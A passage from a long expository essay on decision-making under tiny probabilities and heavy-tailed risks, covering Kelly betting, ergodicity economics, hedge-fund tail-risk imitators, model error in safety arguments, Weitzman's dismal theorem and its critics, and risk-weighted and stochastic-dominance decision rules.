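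The opening example shows what he means. An agent that stakes everything beats the Kelly gambler only if it wins every round, which has a probability of 0.7%. If it does, it ends with about 21,000 times its starting wealth, compared with 139 times for the Kelly gambler. If the agent values each dollar equally, that advantage is worth the risk. Ziemba accepts the point and recommends the Kelly rule as a useful way to invest, not as a requirement of rationality.

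Eden, Samuelson (Larry, not Paul) and Steiner (2026) find in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* that an expected-utility maximiser's choices over a long horizon depend on one or two patterns of good and bad years that will almost certainly never occur. The exceptions are special cases such as logarithmic utility.

In their example, a stock multiplies the money in it by 1.10 in a good year and by 0.20 in a bad one. Bad years have a probability of 5%, and cash loses 3% every year. The investor picks a fixed division between the two, and the utility of a final wealth of w is w − 1/w. This is almost linear for the rich but falls without limit near ruin. If all the money is in the stock, the expected value of w grows by

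0.95 × 1.10 + 0.05 × 0.20 − 1 = 5.5% a year

while the expected value of 1/w grows by

0.95/1.10 + 0.05/0.20 − 1 ≈ 11.4% a year

Over a long enough horizon, the risk of ruin outweighs the likely gains, even though an investor with everything in the stock will almost certainly grow rich, so the investor keeps about 13% in cash. Nearly all the weight given to ruin in this decision comes from histories in which about 22% of the years are bad. The chance of that many bad years in a century is less than one in 100 million.

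So tiny probabilities can control an agent's choices even without an adversary or a vast stake, if ordinary gains and losses compound for long enough. Eden and her coauthors leave open whether maximising expected utility is rational over such long horizons.

### The ergodicity debate

The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators think the mistake is taking expected values at all. A process is ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value, and wealth that compounds is usually not ergodic. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Adamou discuss a gamble in which the player's expected wealth rises by 5% a round, but anyone who keeps playing loses about 5% a round in the long run. This happens if a fair coin flip multiplies the player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The two factors average 1.05, but one win and one loss together multiply the money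 by 0.9, or about 0.95 per round.

Their alternative, ergodicity economics, is to maximise the growth rate of wealth over time. This gives the Kelly rule when gains and losses multiply, and ordinary expected value when they add. Peters argued in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) that Bernoulli's logarithm was a growth rate, which Bernoulli had mistaken for a fact about how people value money. Peters went further in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), accusing economists of an "indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity".

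Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no such assumption, since it also ranks gambles that someone faces only once. They also give a case in which growth rates seem to recommend the wrong choice. Someone with 10,000 dollars must choose between two processes that each last three rounds:

- Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 in every round, so they are certain to end with less than a cent.
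- Process B multiplies it by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000.

In powers of ten, A's growth rate is −3 per round, and B's is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19. Someone who maximises the growth rate must therefore choose A, which is certain to leave them poor, even though B gives them a better than 99.9% chance of 10 million dollars.

Over 100,000 rounds, the disaster in B would happen about ten times, and B's low growth rate would be a good reason for caution. Over three rounds, the disaster almost certainly won't happen. The growth rate describes the result of reinvesting for long enough, which takes longer the rarer the loss is. So an agent can't use it to judge how much to fear a rare loss over a short period.

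Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, adds that growth rates can't be used to answer ordinary questions such as how much to save for retirement. Under expected utility theory, people with logarithmic utility should invest the growth-maximising share in a risky asset, and people who are more averse to risk should invest less.

The main experimental evidence for Peters's view is *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder and colleagues, 2021). Subjects chose as if they had nearly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth, and nearly linear utility when gambles added to or subtracted from it. Doctor and colleagues object that subjects made 312 choices in each condition but were paid according to only ten of them, with a cap of about 560 dollars. The outcomes of the multiplying gambles were also harder to see, which could by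 itself have made people more cautious. Even if the result is right, it doesn't show how people should choose.

### Steady gains that hide a rare loss

So far the agent has known the chance of ruin, but someone who invests through a manager may see only the yearly results. A manager who sells insurance against rare disasters will usually report steady gains. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that no fee system based on yearly results alone can separate such a manager from a skilled one.

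Their argument, set out in an earlier version called *The Hedge Fund Game*, starts with a skilled manager who beats a safe investment by 10% every year. A manager with no skill can imitate this record without knowing how the other achieves it. With a fund of 100 million dollars, the imitator sells 110 million contracts that each pay one dollar if some event with a probability of 1/11 occurs. At a fair price these bring in 10 million dollars, so the fund holds 110 million and can pay every claim. There are then two possibilities:

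- With probability 10/11 the event doesn't occur, and the fund has gained 10%.
- With probability 1/11 it does, and the fund has nothing left.

The expected value is still 100 million. (Interest on the safe investment comes on top in both managers' funds.) The chance of a clean ten-year record is

(10/11)¹⁰ ≈ 38.6%

An imitator who aims to beat the safe investment by only 2% a year can sell insurance against rarer events, and has an 82% chance of going ten years without one.

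Suppose an investor thinks that one manager in ten is skilled and the rest are imitators. After ten clean years at 10%, the probability that a given manager is skilled has risen only to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.386) ≈ 22%

This is the difficulty of checking rare-event forecasts again, except that here someone has chosen the risk so that the record will look good.

The imitator also earns a lot from the usual fees, which are 2% of the fund each year and 20% of the profits above the safe return. Foster and Young calculate that over ten years, on a fund of 100 million dollars, the imitator can expect to earn over 40 million and the skilled manager over 80 million. Investors who choose the imitator lose nothing in expectation before fees, so their expected loss is the fees they pay to a manager with no skill.

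Foster and Young consider several ways to keep imitators out:

- A high-water mark allows a bonus only when the fund is worth more than ever before. But the imitator's fund reaches a new high every year until it collapses.
- Investors can hold back the bonus for ten years. If the fund survives, it has outgrown the safe investment by about 216 million dollars after management fees, so a 20% bonus is worth about 43 million. With a 38.6% chance of collecting it, the imitator still expects about 17 million. (Foster and Young's own figure is 43 million, because they apply the percentage gain to the fund's final size.)
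- Managers can be required to keep some of their own money in the fund. The imitator's share doesn't lose value in expectation, so this is little deterrent, and the manager may be able to insure it elsewhere.
- Investors can demand a deposit that they keep if the fund fails.

The deposit looks most promising, but it drives away skilled managers too. Suppose it is 10 million dollars. A skilled manager could instead invest that money alone and gain 15.9 million over the decade, so the fees must be worth more than that. The imitator has a 61.4% chance of losing the 10 million and a 38.6% chance of collecting the fees. That is worth accepting when the fees exceed

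0.614 × 10 / 0.386 ≈ 15.9 million

which is exactly the same condition. The result assumes that the imitator cares only about expected earnings. A cautious one might stay away, but could also spread the risk by running several funds that depend on different events.

Knowing how a manager makes money does help. Foster and Young conclude that investors need to see managers' positions and strategies, though they warn that a clever imitator can disguise these. They add that the manager need not be dishonest. Someone who has sold cover for years without a claim may believe that the profits come from skill.

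Their theorem shows what imitators could do but doesn't estimate how many there are. *Tail risk and hedge fund returns* (2012) gives some evidence that the risk itself is common. Funds that lose value when the danger of a market crash rises earn on average over 6% a year more than funds protected against it, and the funds that suffered most in the 1998 crisis also did worse than their peers in 2007–2008. The study concludes that a significant part of hedge fund returns is payment for selling disaster insurance. This payment can be fair, as it was for the man who insured Caius's ship, if investors know that they are selling insurance. If they mistake the returns for skill, they will pay too much for it and may reinvest everything each year. If an imitator's fund has a 10% chance of ruin each year, its chance of lasting fifty years is less than 1%.

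## Model error and heavy-tailed losses

An investor who inspects a fund's positions still needs someone to calculate how likely a ruinous loss is. If the answer is one in a billion, a mistake in the calculation is probably far more likely than the loss. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how much the chance of such a mistake changes the estimated risk.

Let X be the catastrophe and let A be the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so

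P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) is P(X given A) × P(A). The same goes for the other term, and therefore

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X given A). Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. Then

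P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. An agent that trusts the report and sells a billion dollars of cover for 2 dollars thinks it is making a dollar, but its expected payout is about 1,000 dollars.

A more reassuring report would barely lower the total probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist once put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example lowers the total only from 1.001 in a million to 1 in a million. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible would not change the second term.

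One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for P(not A). Ord et al. cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many papers have flaws too minor for retraction. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because the theory of his time did not include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the result, and hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

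When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in its argument is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than stated, because almost any other figure is higher. With ordinary probabilities, the risk could just as easily be lower. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the problem. If it also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk falls to about two in a billion.

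Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take the report's figure at face value, the risk is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Two particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the stars, and one analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

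In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if it had not survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year, but by then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of the faulty argument.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was stronger because it had three layers:

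- Any black holes it made should evaporate at once.
- If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays.
- If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues ask how small the chance must be that the safety argument is flawed (not A) and the collider destroys the Earth (X). Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, P(X given not A) × P(not A) must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if P(not A) is only 1 in 10,000, P(X given not A) must be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. They concluded that the safety report shouldn't be treated as final, but didn't claim that the collider was dangerous.

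The method's weak point is P(X given not A), the chance of disaster in a situation that, by definition, nobody has analysed correctly. Any figure for it is therefore largely a guess.

### How an unknown scale makes a heavy tail

Model error also affects how large a loss the agent should expect. Suppose losses in a model follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of a loss above 5 is then about 1 in 3.5 million. If there is a 1% chance that the true standard deviation is 3, the chance of such a loss rises to about 1 in 2,100. This calculation uses Ord and colleagues' formula again, with A as the claim that the standard deviation is 1.

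An agent that allows for every possible standard deviation can end up with a heavy-tailed forecast. A tail is thin if the probability of a loss falls at least exponentially as its size grows, as it does in a normal distribution, and heavy if it falls more slowly. The usual example of a heavy tail is a power law, in which

P(loss > x) is proportional to x⁻ᵃ

When *a* is 1, doubling the size of a loss halves its probability, whatever the original size. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail.

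### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman used this effect to question how economists value the risk of climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) considers consumption about two centuries from now, C, after subtracting all climate damage, with consumption today set to 1. Weitzman called the following argument the dismal theorem.

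1. Economists commonly use the utility function U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, utility is −1/C. An extra unit of consumption adds C^(−η), so it matters 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth.
2. Let Y be the logarithm of C, and let β discount the future. The amount of present consumption worth giving up for one more sure unit in the future is then β × E[e^(−ηY)], where E means the expected value.
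3. If Y is normal with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, this amount is finite. It equals β × exp(−ημ + ½η²s²).
4. But nobody knows s. Suppose the agent starts with a prior for s proportional to s^(−k) and learns from n observations. Averaging over the possible values of s gives Y a heavy tail, in which the probability density of a fall to Y = −x shrinks only like 1/x^(n+k).
5. Each disastrous value of x therefore contributes roughly e^(ηx)/x^(n+k). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the total is infinite.

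If η is above 1, the expected utility of the future is also minus infinity, and more evidence doesn't change this. With η at 2 and n + k at 10, the contributions shrink until x is 5, where consumption is 0.7% of today's, and then grow without limit. With n + k at 100, they shrink until x is 50.

That second figure also suggests that the infinity isn't really about the climate. If the world now consumes $100 trillion worth of goods a year, an x of 50 means that it would consume about two millionths of a cent's worth. Any society would collapse long before consumption fell that far.

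Weitzman agreed that one can easily remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or limiting utility, but the result then depends heavily on where one sets the cutoff or limit. Weitzman (2011) added that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) still presents the theorem in much the same form.

### What the theorem needs

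The economist William Nordhaus, who built the widely used climate model DICE, thought the dismal theorem applied much less often than Weitzman suggested. He first replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and expanded his case in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), which uses earthquakes to explain what an infinite expected loss would mean. Suppose planners ignore earthquakes rarer than once a century and forbid building within 100 metres of a fault. As they consider rarer and rarer earthquakes, the best distance usually approaches a limit. Under the dismal theorem it would keep rising, to 200 metres, 400, 1,000 and so on, so there would be no best policy.

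This happens only if utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, which Nordhaus finds unrealistic. A society with such a utility function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 10^(−1,000,000). For the same reason, the Kelly gambler gave up a fortune to avoid a tiny chance of ruin.

The tail must also be heavy enough. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a share c of today's is proportional to cᵃ. The loss of utility at that level grows like 1/c^(η−1), so the expected loss is finite if

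a > η − 1

Nordhaus estimated *a* from large falls in national output and consumption, mainly using records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. With an *a* of 3, expected utility is finite unless η is at least 4, which is higher than people's choices normally imply. (Nordhaus gives the same threshold for the quantity in Weitzman's theorem, but there it should be 3, because the value of an extra unit grows faster than the loss of utility.)

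These records may be a poor guide to a global catastrophe, since a country in crisis can trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, starts from climate models instead. Suppose consumption falls like T^(−γ) at high levels of warming T, and the probability density of T falls like T^(−g). Expected utility is then finite only if

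g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

This is Nordhaus's condition with *a* equal to (g − 1)/γ. In DICE γ is 2, and in a well-known model of the climate's sensitivity g is 2, so *a* is 1/2 and expected utility is minus infinity once η reaches 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage function, that threshold for η falls to about 1.15. The two sides therefore disagree about how heavy the tail is in a range where nobody has observations.

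Other critics tried to show that the tail must have an upper limit. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Millner adds that warming takes time, so in a simple physical model the warming by any given date has a limit, however sensitive the climate is.

But a limit on temperature doesn't limit the damage. Millner notes that under the usual damage formulas, people still consume something even when the average temperature is high enough to boil blood. If consumption instead falls to zero at a temperature the planet could reach, expected utility is again minus infinity for any η of 1 or more.

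Other critics, including Horowitz, Lange and Karp, objected that Weitzman had valued only the first tiny unit of protection. If people can set aside a definite amount for the future, consumption can't fall below that amount. Further units then no longer have unlimited value, and the best amount to set aside is finite. Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that anyone can guarantee such a transfer, because the climate may destroy what they set aside.

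### Putting a limit on the loss

Weitzman made the answer finite by assuming that people die if consumption falls below some level D, and giving death a utility of zero. He set D by asking how much extra consumption people would require to accept a small risk of death. Someone who wants 1% more consumption in return for a 1 in 10,000 risk has a ratio of 0.01/0.0001, or 100. Call this ratio λ. With η at 2, D is then 1/(1 + λ), and a person with consumption C has a utility of

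(1 + λ) − 1/C

Let w be the share of consumption that is just worth giving up to remove a probability q of death. The utility of paying must equal the expected utility of not paying:

(1 + λ) − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q) × λ, and therefore w = qλ / (1 + qλ)

| Probability removed (q) | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
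| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹² % | 10⁻¹¹ % | 10⁻¹⁰ % |

Weitzman takes 100 as a rough value for a single life and assumes the figure for civilisation, or for life on Earth, is much higher. The 83% in the table is his own example. The limit removes the infinity, but the price still depends on q × λ, and people know least about these two numbers.

The last row shows how the limit affects a mugging. An agent with λ at 10,000 would give up nearly everything to remove a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, but almost nothing to remove the 10⁻¹⁶ chance in Bostrom's story. A limit on utility can therefore protect an agent from muggers without making it ignore a serious danger, provided the probabilities are this far apart.

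Millner prefers a smooth utility function that stays finite at zero consumption. He cites Chichilnisky's theorem that, with bounded utility, sufficiently improbable events can't reverse a preference between two policies.

However, limits on each person's utility don't guarantee a limit for society. Suppose a type-m person has a utility of −1/(0.1 + C)^m, which is never below −10^m, and a share 1/2^m of the population is of type m, for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If consumption falls to zero, the average loss is

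10/2 + 100/4 + 1,000/8 + … = 5 + 25 + 125 + …

which has no finite total. In a population of about eight billion the sum would stop near m = 33, but the single most cautious person would account for about 80% of it. This is a simpler version of an example of Millner's, which uses the theorem of Harsanyi's that made the morally uncertain agent reckless. One could reply that society shouldn't add up utilities in this way, but then it needs some other way to decide how bad a catastrophe is.

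The usual models also let consumption collapse without anyone dying. Millner suggests adding up the amounts by which each living person's utility exceeds a fixed level. This dampens the effect of catastrophes on the total, but someone still has to choose the level.

The argument has continued outside economics journals. CleanTechnica's *how climate economics got the risks wrong* (2026) criticises DICE for using averages that obscure catastrophic outcomes, which makes more warming seem acceptable.

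### Whether a disaster happens and how bad it is

The two checks on tail forecasts showed that being right about how often disasters happen isn't enough. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) distinguishes a forecast with only two possible results, such as "disaster" or "no disaster", from a payoff that depends on how large the disaster is.

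Suppose two hazards each have a 1% chance per year of causing a loss of at least 1 million dollars, and a forecaster has both probabilities exactly right. When the first hazard strikes, the average loss is 1.1 million. Losses from the second follow a power law with an *a* of 1.16, which Taleb associates with the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the land. For a power law with *a* above 1, the average loss above a threshold K is

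K × a / (a − 1)

or 7.25 million dollars here. The expected annual loss is 11,000 dollars from the first hazard and 72,500 from the second. An agent that sells full cover against either for 20,000 dollars expects to gain 9,000 a year on the first and lose 52,500 on the second. If *a* were 1 or less, the expected loss would be infinite, although the forecast would still be perfectly accurate.

The difference is hard to detect from experience. Losses above a billion dollars happen about once in 300,000 years but account for about a third of the second hazard's expected loss. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on their annual probability would fall to the true figure only after about 900,000 years without such a loss.

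Taleb gives an example in which the forecast is right and the bet still loses money. A fund gains 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's price movement, and predicts that x will average less than 1 over a week. If x is 1 on five days and 0 on two, the fund gains 2. If x is 0 on six days and 5 on the seventh, it loses 18. The average is 0.71 in both weeks, so the prediction is correct both times. Similarly, Morgan Stanley bet on a fall in the American housing market in 2007. The market fell much further than the bank had allowed for, and the bank lost $10 billion.

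Taleb concludes that people who manage risk should never work with probabilities alone, and dismisses calibration as an academic exercise except in simple bets. In a later exchange, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that research on forecasting tournaments never claimed to describe the tails of distributions, and that people can improve probability estimates and also take extreme risks seriously. Yes-or-no questions can also be used to estimate the size of losses. A forecaster could estimate the chance of a loss above 1 million dollars, above 10 million, above 100 million and so on, and the expected loss is the area under the resulting curve. But a tournament can test only the estimates for thresholds that losses cross fairly often, which leaves out the part of the curve that matters most for the second hazard.

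People who sell protection against disasters have to choose how much weight to give the tail. *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (2026) studies bonds whose buyers lose money if a disaster occurs. It compares the expected value, which weighs all outcomes equally, with the average of only the losses beyond a chosen percentile. For the worst 1% of years, that average is $1.1 million for the first hazard and $7.25 million for the second. The average shows a difference between the hazards that the 1% forecast does not, but calculating it requires already knowing the shape of the tail.

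### How this differs from a mugging

For both Weitzman's agent and the mugger's victim, expected value depends mostly on the outcomes for which there is the least evidence, and it may not be finite if utility is unbounded. De Blanc proved a similar result for an agent that assigns nonzero probability to every computable hypothesis.

But unlike the mugger's threat, the evidence that the climate is dangerous doesn't come from someone trying to get money. Weitzman drew on 22 published studies and a record of how warming releases more greenhouse gases from soils. He roughly estimated that doubling carbon dioxide had a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C, but called these figures "wildly uncertain". Nordhaus objected that Weitzman had averaged the upper limits from separate studies, when he should have combined the studies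 first and then found the upper limit. With one sample of 10 observations and another of 10,000, averaging the limits gives a figure more than ten times too high. Yet even if the true chance of extreme warming were a thousandth of Weitzman's estimate, it would still be far above the 10⁻¹⁶ that Pascal gives the mugger, and an agent that ignores probabilities below one in a million would have to consider it.

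Weitzman also worries less about some other disasters because there is more evidence about how likely they are. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroids' orbits and past impacts, so the chance of a very large impact in the next two centuries is small and fairly well established. Countless genetic mutations have already occurred in nature, which gives some reason to doubt that modified crops will overrun wild plants. There is no comparable record of what happens when people add this much greenhouse gas to the atmosphere this quickly.

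*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about warnings of AI disaster, which it compares to engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Like people who warn about AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper dismisses the comparison with Pascal's mugging because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Someone who invents a danger could still exploit model error. If an agent gives every safety argument a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and assumes a one in a thousand chance of disaster whenever the argument fails, anyone can make it take a one in a million risk seriously just by describing the disaster. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping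 it seems just as dangerous.

That reply depends on the same exact balance as Hiller and Hasan's reply to the mugger. A less demanding answer is that P(X given not A) should differ from case to case. A mistake in an argument that pencils are safe would give the agent almost no reason to fear pencils, but a mistake in a collider's safety report would leave open a danger that physicists had thought worth investigating. The agent therefore has to ask what evidence there would be for the danger without the safety argument.

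## Decision rules for harms that are rare but real

People who run dangerous systems rarely ask whether a risk is too small to matter. Nobody thinks pilots or building inspectors are victims of Pascal's mugging because they guard against unlikely disasters. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, so the chance of a failure on a typical flight is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Airliners can still fly and land with one engine out, regulators make pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and crews plan before take-off what to do if an engine stops. Engine failures now cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, and any single briefing or training session lowers the risk by much less than that. Buildings collapse perhaps once in a million building-years, and people still expect inspectors to work carefully.

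Voting is another example. In an election with N voters, a simple estimate of the chance that one vote decides the result is between 1/N and 10/N, depending on how close the election is. Suppose it is 1/N, and the better government would be worth 100 dollars to each of N people. The expected benefit of a vote is then

1/N × N × 100 = 100 dollars

whatever N is. An agent that ignored chances below one in a million would vote in a small country and stay at home in a large one, though its vote would do as much good in expectation in either. The leverage penalty also made the expected value of a mugger's promise the same whatever its size. But the voter's 1/N comes from a model of how people vote, which anyone can compare with past elections.

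A probability of one in a million is therefore not small enough to make a case a Pascal's mugging, and even a much smaller probability need not make it one. Astronomers might calculate from good data that a new sky survey has a one in a trillion chance of preventing an impact that would end humanity. If someone assigns the same probability to a stranger's story, that figure is little more than a guess and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

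How small a risk looks also depends on whether one counts a single act or many repetitions of it. On a rough estimate for Britain, crossing a road once without looking has about an 8 in a million chance of causing serious injury. Someone who did this every day for sixty years would have about a 16% chance of serious injury.

None of this proves that people spend the right amount on safety. Airlines may be too careful, and some asteroid research may be a poor use of money. But judging either case requires comparing costs with expected benefits, which one can't do after dismissing the risk in advance.

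### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

People often pay more than the expected loss to be rid of a danger. Bernoulli argued that they do so because money matters more to someone who has less of it. Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, they may also do so because they care more about how badly a gamble could turn out than about how well.

The agent puts the possible outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

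REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xᵢ)) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)]

The sum runs from i = 2 to n. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is below p, the agent gives the possible improvements less weight and is more cautious.

Take an agent that values money linearly, has r(p) = p², and faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 dollars. The worst outcome is −1,000,000, and the agent has a 0.9999 chance of the improvement to zero, so the risk is worth

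−1,000,000 + 0.9999² × 1,000,000 ≈ −200 dollars

An expected-value maximiser would count it as −100. This agent's figure is double that because its r is p², the chance of succeeding in both of two independent tries. It therefore values any gamble as if it would play twice and keep the worse result, which gives the loss two chances to happen. The agent pays up to 200 dollars to remove the risk and charges at least 200 to take it on, so it can take on the risk without expecting to lose money even if it has underestimated the danger by nearly half.

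This makes the agent more vulnerable to threats. The agent treats a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a vast harm as a 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance, so a mugger needs to threaten only half as much. But a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a reward gets a weight of only 10⁻³², so Bostrom's mugger would have to promise more than 10³² happy days for a wallet worth one day, instead of just over 10¹⁶. If utility is unbounded, some promise and some threat will still be large enough to sway the agent, so it remains reckless about both goods and harms. It could resist every threat of a given probability only if r reached 1 before the probability did, which would mean ignoring its worst outcomes, as tail discounters do.

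The agent's caution also depends on how many choices it considers together. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value throughout if they thought about the larger series to which a decision belongs. If our agent is offered 150 dollars to bear the risk above, it refuses, because it counts the risk as a 200-dollar loss. If it considers 100,000 independent contracts of this kind at once, it counts the losses as only about 118 dollars per contract, since the total is unlikely to be far above its average, so it should accept them all. Considering risks together works much less well for a pandemic or an asteroid, which would harm everyone at once.

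Risk-weighting also violates Independence, and an opponent can exploit this to impose a guaranteed loss on the agent. Suppose a fair coin flip will decide whether the agent faces the 1 in 10,000 risk. If the agent does face it, a seller will offer full insurance for 150 dollars.

- If the agent plans to buy the cover, it has an even chance of paying 150 dollars. This counts as −150 + 0.5² × 150, or −112.50.
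- If it plans to go without, it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing 1,000,000, which counts as about −100.

Before the toss, the agent prefers not to buy cover. After an unlucky toss it will want to buy, because it then counts the risk as −200. The seller can therefore charge it 5 dollars before the toss for a promise not to offer the cover. An agent with foresight expects −112.50 if it waits and about −105 if it pays, so it pays. Whatever happens, it ends up 5 dollars worse off than if it had waited and then refused the cover. Kosonen's money pump against discounters works the same way.

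### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a much less demanding rule than any of these. An agent may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of outcome and more likely to reach some. For example, a ticket that pays 2 dollars if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays 1 dollar if it lands heads. Buchak's theory already forbids dominated options.

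Tarsney shows that the rule becomes much stricter for an agent that cares about the total amount of good in the world and is very unsure what that total is. Otherwise, the rule seems far too permissive, since it would let someone choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

Suppose an action has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Let the background be the number of lives that other events will save, which the agent can't affect. The agent is so unsure of this number that 98, 99 and 100 each have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The action then changes the chance that the overall total is at least 100 in two ways:

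- If the background is 98 or 99 and the action saves two lives, the total reaches 100 when it otherwise wouldn't have. This has a probability of ½ × 2/1,000, or 1 in 1,000.
- If the background is exactly 100 and the action causes a death, the total falls short when it otherwise wouldn't have. This has a probability of ½ × 1/1,000, or 1 in 2,000.

Acting therefore raises the chance of a total of at least 100. The same is true of every other total if each possible background number is less than twice as likely as each of the two numbers just below it. Acting then stochastically dominates doing nothing, so even a very cautious agent has to act if it accepts stochastic dominance.

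This works only if the probabilities in the tails of the background distribution fall no faster than exponentially. In a normal distribution, they fall faster. Far below the centre, each number is many times more likely than the one below it, so the possible death would matter more than the two lives saved.

In Tarsney's main example, the agent is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of its central value, and the tails are exponential. An action has a 50% chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving lives. The table gives the chance of success the action needs. The last row extends Tarsney's calculation to a larger stake.

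| Lives saved if it succeeds | Chance needed for a higher expected value | Chance needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.000025% | 0.30% |

The rule agrees almost exactly with expected value when stakes are ordinary. Once stakes are very large, raising them further no longer lowers the probability needed for dominance, so a mugger gains nothing by naming a larger figure.

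More generally, suppose an agent can either do a sure good worth s lives or take a long shot at an enormous one. Let W be the width of the narrowest range that has a 50% chance of containing the background. The long shot dominates only if its probability is above roughly

s / W

Tarsney thinks W should be at least a billion lives for anyone who cares about the whole universe, whose size has no known upper limit. Given a choice between saving one life for certain and any long shot with a probability much below one in a billion, the agent may then choose either.

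The result holds only if the background is independent of what the action achieves, which isn't always true. An agent that is unsure which animals are conscious, for example, is unsure both how much suffering there is elsewhere and how much good it does by helping animals. Tarsney also leaves open what happens if the universe is infinite.

The rule usually doesn't constrain someone who cares only about their own money, because they have too little background uncertainty. In the earlier example, cover against a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 dollars costs 110 dollars. Going without cover has the higher expected value, but with exponential tails it dominates buying cover only if the rest of the agent's wealth is uncertain enough that W reaches about 7.5 million dollars. Under the rule, most householders may therefore insure, but a very rich agent with uncertain investments should not.

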